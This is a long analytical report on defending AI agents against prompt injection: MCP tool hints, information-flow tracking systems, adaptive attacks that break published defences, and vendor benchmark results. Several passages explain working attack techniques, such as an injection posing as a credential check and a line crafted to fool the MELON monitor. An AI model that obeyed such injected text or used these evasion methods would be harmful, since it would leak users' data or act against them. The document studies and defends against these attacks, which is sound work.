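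Many tools have no hints. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), Trofimov and Novikov queried the remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and received descriptions of 98,291 tools, of which 26.0% had no hints. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on each of them. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its random sample of servers, and every server labelled either all of its tools or none.

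A host that follows the defaults has to assume that an unlabelled tool may bring in hostile text and may change things. The defaults don't cover whether the tool reads private data, so the host has to guess. If it treats the tool as reading private data, a single unlabelled tool is enough to break the Rule of Two, and most users would have to approve almost everything. If it doesn't, it will miss tools that do read private data, such as those with access to a mailbox.

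### What hints can't do

The Model Context Protocol project considered the lethal trifecta in its March 2026 post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* and concluded that risk is a property of the session rather than of any single tool. Whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. In one published attack, researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event with a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

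A server can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for example by marking it as read-only and then using it to delete the user's files. Under MCP, hosts should therefore distrust hints unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to let each host decide. A company that runs its own servers can base its policy on their hints, but hints from an unknown server are only informative. In practice, most hosts trust any server the user has chosen to install.

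Deliberately false labels matter less for the attacks that Willison and Meta had in mind. In the GitHub theft, every tool did what its maker intended, and accurate labels would have revealed the combination of capabilities.

The Model Context Protocol post stresses that hints don't enforce anything. Guaranteeing that a tool can't leak data requires network controls or a sandbox. Hints can still trigger such controls. For example, a host could block all open-world tools once the session has accessed private data. When the post appeared, no host let users filter tools by their hints. The post describes GitHub's read-only mode as the closest equivalent in production, with a take-up of about 17%.

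### The proposed trust and sensitivity labels

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed labels that come closer to [A] and [B]. Morrow summarized them in November 2025 in a change linked from *SEP-1862*, a related proposal. Servers would label the results of a call as well as the tool. The labels could mark a result as sensitive, private, taken from the open world or possibly malicious, and could identify its source. Search results often mix a colleague's file with a stranger's, so each item could have its own label. The host would carry the labels forward through the session.

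This would help with the inbox because a mail server could label every message as private and also label those from outside the company as untrusted. A hint on the whole mail tool can't distinguish between messages this way.

The latest published status, in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of 20 April 2026, lists the proposal as a draft and leaves open whether the protocol should have labels on results at all. The group that Morrow and Reichel lead can only make recommendations. The announcement of the 28 July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes many changes, including stricter sign-in rules and a new way for a server to request the user's confirmation during a call, but no trust or sensitivity labels.

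That version also removed MCP's own sessions, so each request to a server now stands alone. The agent's session isn't affected, because the host manages the context window. If a server needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it can give the model an identifier to pass back. But the host has to keep the record of what the agent has read, because a hijacked model could leave the identifier out.

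### How often tools supply all three capabilities

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the trifecta's three capabilities are. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and people corrected its work. The researchers then ran the suspicious tools in Cursor, with planted data where possible, to see what they could do. They confirmed 487 tools that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data out. Only two tools, and two servers, could do all three.

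These numbers are probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to obtain, and others needed elaborate setups or didn't run reliably. The classification of mail tools is also questionable. In their attack tests, Zhao and colleagues used mail tools as a source of hostile text in some cases and of private data in another, but they counted only 11 tools in the whole collection as both. They also looked only for ways to send data out, so the count is more relevant to Willison's trifecta than to Meta's [C], which also covers changing state.

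Even so, checking servers one at a time achieves little, because few of them have all three capabilities on their own. On these figures, a user who connected five servers at random would have all three about 5% of the time, rising to about 21% with ten servers and about 60% with twenty. Real users don't choose at random, and people who want an assistant will usually connect their mail early.

Zhao and colleagues also built ten attack chains from popular tools, nine of them across different servers, and ran each ten times with automatic execution. Data leaked in 36 of 100 runs and at least once in nine of ten chains. The tenth chain combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection, and the model never connected them. Whether an attack worked also depended heavily on the model. When the researchers tried one chain on several models, GPT-5 and Claude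 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt.

Data can also cross between servers without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that spread passwords and keys this way while doing the tasks they were given. Permission to read in one place and to write in another may each be harmless, but together they let the agent copy a key to where it doesn't belong.

### Counting capabilities or following the data

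A rule that counts capabilities can reject an agent that never uses its tools together. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that such rules are too coarse. They point out that an agent can use the same tool to send a harmless email based only on a public document and one that depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, which may be data theft. On this view, a program should track the data and block only the dangerous flow, which is the idea behind taint tracking.

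Suppose a host offers an agent three tools, which read mail, fetch web pages and send mail. Assume for now that the mail tool shows only messages from people the user trusts, so the mail is private but not hostile. The agent has all three properties, so a host that counts them rejects this set of tools unless someone supervises the agent.

A host that tracks data can offer all three tools. It keeps two yes-or-no entries, as in the Chinese Wall comparison, for whether private data (P) and untrusted text (U) have entered the session, and it applies one rule:

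block a send if P and U are both true.

The agent's first uses of the three tools can come in six orders. For each order, the table shows whether the agent's first attempt to send mail goes through under this rule and under two more realistic assumptions.

| Order of first use | Mail only from trusted people | Mail from anyone | Mail from anyone, and the account itself protected |
|---|---|---|---|
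| Read mail, fetch page, send | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fetch page, read mail, send | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read mail, send, fetch page | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fetch page, send, read mail | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send, read mail, fetch page | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send, fetch page, read mail | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With trusted mail, the host blocks two of the six orders in which the agent can use the three tools, while counting would have blocked all six. Tracking may do less well in practice than this suggests, because the six orders aren't equally common. Someone who asks the agent to look something up and answer a message needs one of the two blocked orders. After the agent has used all three tools, the host also has to block every later email in that session.

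If the inbox accepts mail from anyone, reading it brings in both private data and untrusted text. The agent can't send anything afterwards, which blocks a third order.

The rule also has a gap. Suppose the agent fetches a page before it has read any mail, and the page tells it to ask the user's friends for money. No private data has entered the session, so the host lets the message go. If the agent had a tool for deleting calendar entries, the page could have it empty the calendar in the same way. The rule expresses Willison's trifecta, which concerns theft, and it loses the protection against other damage that Meta added. The host needs a second rule:

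block a change to a sensitive system if U is true.

Counting the user's mail account as a sensitive system, because friends trust mail from it, blocks a fourth order. The agent can then send mail only before it has read anything, which makes it of little use as an email assistant.

Tracking whole sessions is therefore almost as strict as counting for an agent that has to combine its tools. It helps people who have many tools connected but use only a few in each session. They can leave the mail server connected while the agent researches a holiday, and the host intervenes only if the agent starts to mix the two. To allow more, a program has to track individual pieces of data or keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

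### FIDES, CaMeL and checked programs

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, attaches labels to data. Microsoft explains the general method, called information-flow control. Each piece of data has an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as public or a list of people who may read it. Anything derived from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. For the lists of readers, that means

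readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Alice, Bob and Charlie may read one document and Bob and Dana may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted if either document was. Before a tool call, the program checks the labels against its policy, so it could let the agent send the summary to Bob but not to Alice.

Such labels spread quickly because everything the model writes after reading an untrusted page may depend on that page. To limit this, FIDES can hide a tool's result from the main model. The model sees only a name for the result and can use that name to pass the result to another tool without reading it, so the context window stays trusted.

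CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before any untrusted data arrives. If a user asks the agent to find a restaurant's opening hours on its website and email them to Anna, one model is given only this request and writes a short program to fetch the page, extract the hours and send them to Anna. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the hours. Hidden text on the page can make the second model return the wrong hours, but it can't add a step or change the recipient. CaMeL's weakness is that some requests can't be planned in advance, such as "do whatever the email from the landlord asks", because the plan has to come from the email.

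Another way to enforce the rules is to check the agent's plan with a compiler, the software that translates a program before it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues have the agent write its actions as code in the programming language Scala. In their main example, an agent compares confidential contracts. The contracts arrive in a sealed container, and the agent's code may process them only with functions that can't access files or the network. The result stays sealed, and only someone with permission can open it. If the code could leak a contract, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs.

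The guarantee holds for every possible input, provided the compiler and supporting library are correct. A hostile clause in a contract could still distort the agent's summary. Somebody also has to mark the confidential data and decide what each agent may access, so this approach depends on good labels as much as FIDES does.

### What tracking costs in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues compared two ways of following data on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in banking, Slack, travel and general workplace settings. In the attacked runs, text returned by a tool contains instructions that try to divert the agent. The researchers ran both policies in FORGE, their own monitoring program, which records every message and tool result and notes which earlier ones could have influenced it. Before an action, FORGE checks this record against written rules. Its version of the trifecta takes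 one line:

Deny(a) ⇐ ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a).

An action is tainted if it depends on untrusted input, either directly or through any chain of earlier steps, and the same applies to secrets. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in the conversation it was given, so for a single agent with one context window, the line above gives the same results as the two entries P and U. FORGE can separate flows more finely when several agents have different contexts.

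The policies in the comparison go further than that line. The first, based on FIDES, forbids any consequential action once the context contains untrusted text. It also forbids sending confidential data to anyone not authorized to receive it. The second, which Palumbo and colleagues call a provenance policy, checks whether the user requested the action's effect and where the action's target came from. In the restaurant example, the FIDES-based policy would stop the email to Anna because the agent has read a web page. The provenance policy could allow it because the user asked for an email and named Anna.

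The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each configuration ran five times on 97 tasks without an attack and 949 with one. The table gives the results with AgentDojo's built-in defence switched on. This defence repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence alone | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
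| With a filter on tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, and the difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is within the variation between rounds. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked the harmful call. Without those, the rates are 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check.

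The policies differ much more in how many tasks they let the agent finish. The provenance policy stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and the FIDES policy about 60%. This supports the critics' argument that it matters which flows a program blocks. But the test ran FIDES's policy inside a competing product, not in FIDES itself, and Palumbo and colleagues wrote the policy that did better.

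None of the configurations applies the Rule of Two, so the comparison doesn't establish that tracking data lets an agent finish more tasks than counting properties does. The tool filter comes closest to limiting capabilities. Before the task starts, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. With this filter, the agent finished more tasks than under either policy, but 3.1% of attacks succeeded. A user who can tolerate that rate might reasonably prefer the filter, though attackers can try repeatedly.

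GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are a limited guide to how agents would perform in late 2026. A newer model would probably resist more of these attacks with the built-in defence alone, leaving fewer for the policies to prevent. It might also find a permitted route more often after FORGE blocks a call, which would raise the completion rates. The attacks came from a fixed template and were not designed to get around these particular policies. The policies will forbid the same actions whichever model runs the agent, but the 21-point gap between 62.5% and 83.7% could shrink or grow.

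The policy also has to be correct, because FORGE enforces what somebody wrote before the task began and can't add a condition that person forgot. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate plain English into formal rules, but they warn that the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct and that someone has to check it.

### Theft and destruction need different rules

In *Bounded Agents* (August 2026), Muruaga avoided the problem of the old model by assuming that the attack on the model had already worked. His test program inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the outcome depended only on the controls. He reports that without them, between 75% and 100% of the attempted data thefts in AgentDojo's four settings succeeded. Banning certain combinations of actions within a session reduced this to 0% in all four.

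The ban worked less well against other kinds of damage, as the example of the emptied calendar would suggest. An attacker who wants to delete a file or change a payment may need only one action, so there is no combination to forbid. Muruaga therefore added a check that compares each action with a task description, which whoever starts the session must write in advance. Successful destruction fell from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. In a separate measurement over 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the agent's task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another.

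The remaining 12.1% is high for an attack that changes a payment. Describing the task also helps most when the task is narrow. If the user asks for a refund on one order, the program can reject everything else, but if the user asks it to "sort out my finances", it would allow most of what an attacker might want.

### Flows that the host can't see

Programs that check tool calls can miss harmful actions when the tool is a shell. An agent can save a script that reads a password and sends it to a website, then run it later. At that point the host receives only a command to run a file, which doesn't show what the script does. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE gives no guarantee for network connections that bypass the software it monitors. This gap is serious for OpenClaw and most coding agents because they have a shell.

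*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the tracking into the operating system. It labels files and running programs, and the labels spread whenever a program reads a file or starts another program. Programmers often keep their keys in a file called .env, for example, and ActPlane can enforce the rule "data read from .env must not reach the network" whether the agent reads the file itself or has a script do it. On a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives they tried, which included tool-level tracking in the style of FIDES. It slowed the agents down by 1.9%.

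They also examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Of the 1,361 rules in these files, 16% depended on the order of events or on where data came from, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. Programmers evidently already want this kind of control, but for now they mostly rely on the model to follow written instructions.

ActPlane doesn't look inside files, so it can't distinguish a stranger's message from a friend's if both are in the same mailbox file. It also can't follow data that is sent to a remote MCP server and returned in the result of a later call. The host would have to rely on the server to label the source of that result, and MCP doesn't yet have a standard label for this.

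## Tests of whether models resist injection well enough to drop the rules

Restricting tools and tracking data both stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks, so developers would gladly drop them if models could resist injection unaided. Meta's rule applies only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. When Meta published it in October 2025, the best available evidence suggested that models were far from able to do this. They have improved a great deal since then, but the 2026 results don't yet show that they can do it reliably.

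### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) came out three weeks before the Rule of Two. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences. Ten of these address prompt injection, and the other two mainly address jailbreaking. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

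The designers had got such low figures largely because they tested against fixed attacks. Other people had written these attacks to fool older models, without knowing about the new defence. Designers could also train or tune a defence on similar examples. A good score shows that the defence stops the attacks on the list, but a real attacker would look for wording that it misses. Some designers ran automated attacks, but usually generic ones with a small computing budget.

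Nasr and colleagues let the attacker learn from each failure. In one version, a language model wrote candidate texts, a program tried them on the defended system and scored the results, and the model rewrote the most promising ones. In another, they trained the attacking model itself to get better. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing that would take.

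One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. AgentDojo's built-in defence, which Palumbo and colleagues used in their comparison, works similarly. Fixed attacks succeeded against prompt sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the request didn't help against one successful attack, because the text presented the attacker's demand as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could carry out that request.

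Training models to resist injections worked no better. MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, let through 2% of the fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Of four filters that scan text for injections, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One injection that got past a filter read like a routine office note. It said that company policy required deleting a certain tracking file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block many legitimate notes.

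The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the untrusted text, and MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked. An attacker who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time by adding a line that told any system only summarizing the file to ignore the injected instructions.

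Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The prize fund was $20,000 (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). When they tested people and the automated search on the same scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, and at least one participant succeeded in every case. A group of criminals who share their methods would also need only one successful attack per defence.

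Nasr and colleagues hoped that tougher testing would lead to reliable defences. Willison did not expect any soon, and he thought their results strongly supported the Rule of Two. The models in those tests, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But fixed tests still have the same problem, and much of the 2026 evidence comes from them.

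### What developers measured in 2026

Developers publish their safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from contest entries because they worked on several models. In these scenarios, an injected instruction is meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or transfer money.

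An attacker using these texts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The 15-attempt rate was 0.0% for agents that call tools, 0.3% for coding agents and 4.1% for computer use, in which the agent looks at a screen, clicks and types. Claude ran without the protections Anthropic adds specifically against injection. But other safeguards switched about half of the coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the coding result reflects the product more than Fable 5.1 alone. The older model resisted about equally well.

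Gray Swan also ran the benchmark on other companies' models. This is the closest thing here to an independent comparison, although Anthropic published the results and developers had helped build the test. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best of these models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan probably tested them through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include. Anthropic left out any model that contestants had attacked directly, since many of the attacks would have been tailored to it.

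OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between Astra's 8.5% and Claude's 1.0% is not a reliable measure of which model resists better, because the sets of attacks differ slightly and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on.

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its own automated system, GPT-Red. When the malicious instructions were in third-party content, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, so the attack succeeded on about one query in 480. OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so these attacks are probably easier for Astra to resist than attacks someone else designed differently. The figure is also an average per query and doesn't measure the chance that an attacker succeeds over repeated attempts.

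Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarized Anthropic's June system card, reports that attackers who adapt had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of its injection tests. The browser test used attacks from sessions against an older model, Opus 4.7, and these still worked on newer models that lacked the additional safeguards.

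| Test and model | Does the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 15 | Tool use | 0.0% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 15 | Coding | 0.3% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 15 | Computer use | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan, Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 15 | All three together | 9.2% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's card) | No | 15 | All three together | 8.5% |
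| GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra | Not specified | Average per query | Third-party content | 0.21% |
| Adaptive test, Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 200 per scenario | Coding | 0.41% |

Only the first four rows come from the same run of the same test. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table may already understate how well the best models resist injection.

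### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. The table gives results for other values, starting with p = 5%, which corresponds to a filter that stops 95% of attacks.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
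|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Making a model ten times more resistant therefore means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to succeed. This matters if each attempt costs the attacker something, but an email costs almost nothing to send.

The formula also helps interpret a test with no successes, like the 720 failed attempts on Claude that Anthropic reported in August. If the true success rate were 0.42% per attempt, all 720 would still fail about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible both with a rate of zero and with a rate at which at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about a third of the time.

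How to interpret the 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 depends on what it counts. If it is the rate per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for repeated attempts and is a very good result.

### When attempts are not independent

In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on a computer-use agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 79% after eight attempts, and success would have been practically certain after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

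The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks nearly always work in one scenario and almost never in another, the first few attempts succeed in the easy scenario, and further attempts rarely succeed in the hard one. When p varies like this, using its average in the formula always overstates the chance of at least one success for n greater than 1. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 on the Gray Swan attacks fit this pattern. A rate of 0.6% per attempt would give 8.6% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 6.5%.

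An attacker who learns from failures, by contrast, raises p from one attempt to the next. The first hundred attempts may all fail while the attacker learns what the model rejects. A product that detects repeated attacks and blocks their source lowers p, but this works poorly if the attacker first practises on a private copy of the product.

In a third case, an attacker sends the same email to a thousand people who all use the same assistant. If the text works on one inbox, it will probably work on many others, so the attempts largely succeed or fail together. The average number of victims is still n times p, which for a 0.1% chance and a thousand inboxes is one. But that average could come from many campaigns with no victims and an occasional one with hundreds. For the company running the assistant, this is arguably worse than the same number of thefts spread over time, because one successful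 email could expose a large share of its users' mailboxes before anyone reacts.

An attacker who can practise will send the best text found so far, so p should be that text's success rate, which may be much higher than the average over a list of old attacks.

### The case against relying on resistance

Willison objects that filters that stop 95% of attacks fall short of the standard that parameterized queries set for databases. The calculation above supports him, since there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would get past such a filter.

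In August 2025, Willison quoted the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have become far more resistant since, but Schneier is still right if "secure" means what it means for a database. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown zero successful attacks in every setting, let alone explained why no attack could ever succeed.

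The objection is strongest where the harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall stolen emails, so a user whose agent resists 999 attacks and fails against one still has their whole mailbox stolen. People also trust better models with more, so each successful attack can do more damage. A user who gave a 2024 assistant one folder might now give an agent access to their bank account. A tenfold fall in the attack success rate doesn't help much if each success does ten times the damage.

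### The case for relying on resistance and layers

Developers of these agents can reply that the comparison with databases doesn't hold. Parameterized queries give a database perfect security, and it works just as well with them. But an email assistant that can't read strangers' mail or can't send anything is a different product. Many tasks require all three properties, and people who can't get them from a careful company may turn to OpenClaw. On this view, people should ask whether the agent is safe enough to be worth using. Companies already ask this about their employees, who read strangers' email, know secrets and can send messages, and who sometimes fall for phishing.

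Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests exaggerate the danger because the test attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up the agent, and risks discovery with every failure. This argument is convincing for a company's private tools but weaker for a product with millions of users, because an attacker can open an account and practise at leisure.

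Developers also don't rely on the model alone. Anthropic scans tool results for injections before the model acts on them, and in auto mode a classifier checks the model's actions. Meta's Muse also has its own layers of defense. If a model follows 1% of injections and a separate check misses 5% of the resulting actions, together they let through 0.05% of injections, or one in 2,000, provided their failures are independent. Anthropic is confident enough in this arrangement to have made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which therefore runs with all three properties and asks for approval much less often.

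The weak point is again the assumption that layers fail independently. An attacker can search for a single text that fools both the model and the check, and Nasr and colleagues got past several guardrails used in combination. Layers also helped less in the Opus 4.6 test than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Layers should do better when they examine different things. A classifier that sees only the user's request and the proposed action is harder to fool with the same text, and persuasive text has no effect on a limit enforced by ordinary software. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

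Both sides are right about different agents. A person whose agent handles shopping lists and restaurant bookings can reasonably accept one successful injection in several thousand attempts. A hospital or law firm would be reckless to accept the same rate based on fixed tests, because its records attract attackers who will adapt their methods.

### What would satisfy Meta's proviso

Meta's proviso sets no acceptable failure rate, but one can be calculated from the risk a user will tolerate. If an agent faces 100 injection attempts a year and its user will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious theft in that time, each attempt can have at most about a 0.001% chance of success, or one in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 300,000 independent attempts without a single success. A benchmark of 1,800 fixed attacks is far too small for that, and even a perfect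 score on 300,000 old attacks would be weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

Persuasive evidence would therefore come from months of attacks on the finished product rather than from a benchmark score. The attackers would not work for the developer, would have full knowledge of the defences, and would compete for prizes large enough to attract experts. They would test browsing, coding, mail and computer use separately, with realistic accounts connected. The proviso would be met in a given setting if nobody found an attack that worked more than very rarely, and if this remained true as new techniques appeared and the developer changed the model. As Nasr and colleagues point out, even the best test cannot prove that a defence is secure.

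Meta's bounty for injections against Muse partly takes this form, and it would become real evidence if Meta published how many skilled people had tried, for how long, and what they had found. Research on why injections succeed could also help. If the probes that Ye and colleagues used showed that a model classified text by its actual source rather than its style, a long run of failed attacks would be more convincing, because there would be a reason to expect the next attack to fail too.

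The agent must also keep doing its job. A model could satisfy Meta's wording, "detect and refuse", by refusing every instruction it finds in an email, including a landlord's request to confirm a repair date. So testers have to report how many legitimate tasks the agent completes while resisting the attacks.

No developer has published a result of this kind for any setting. Tool use and coding are the closest, and someone running a low-stakes agent in those settings might reasonably decide that the difference no longer matters to them. Computer use is further away, because attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded far more often there than in any other setting, and an agent that can operate a whole screen can usually reach everything its user can.
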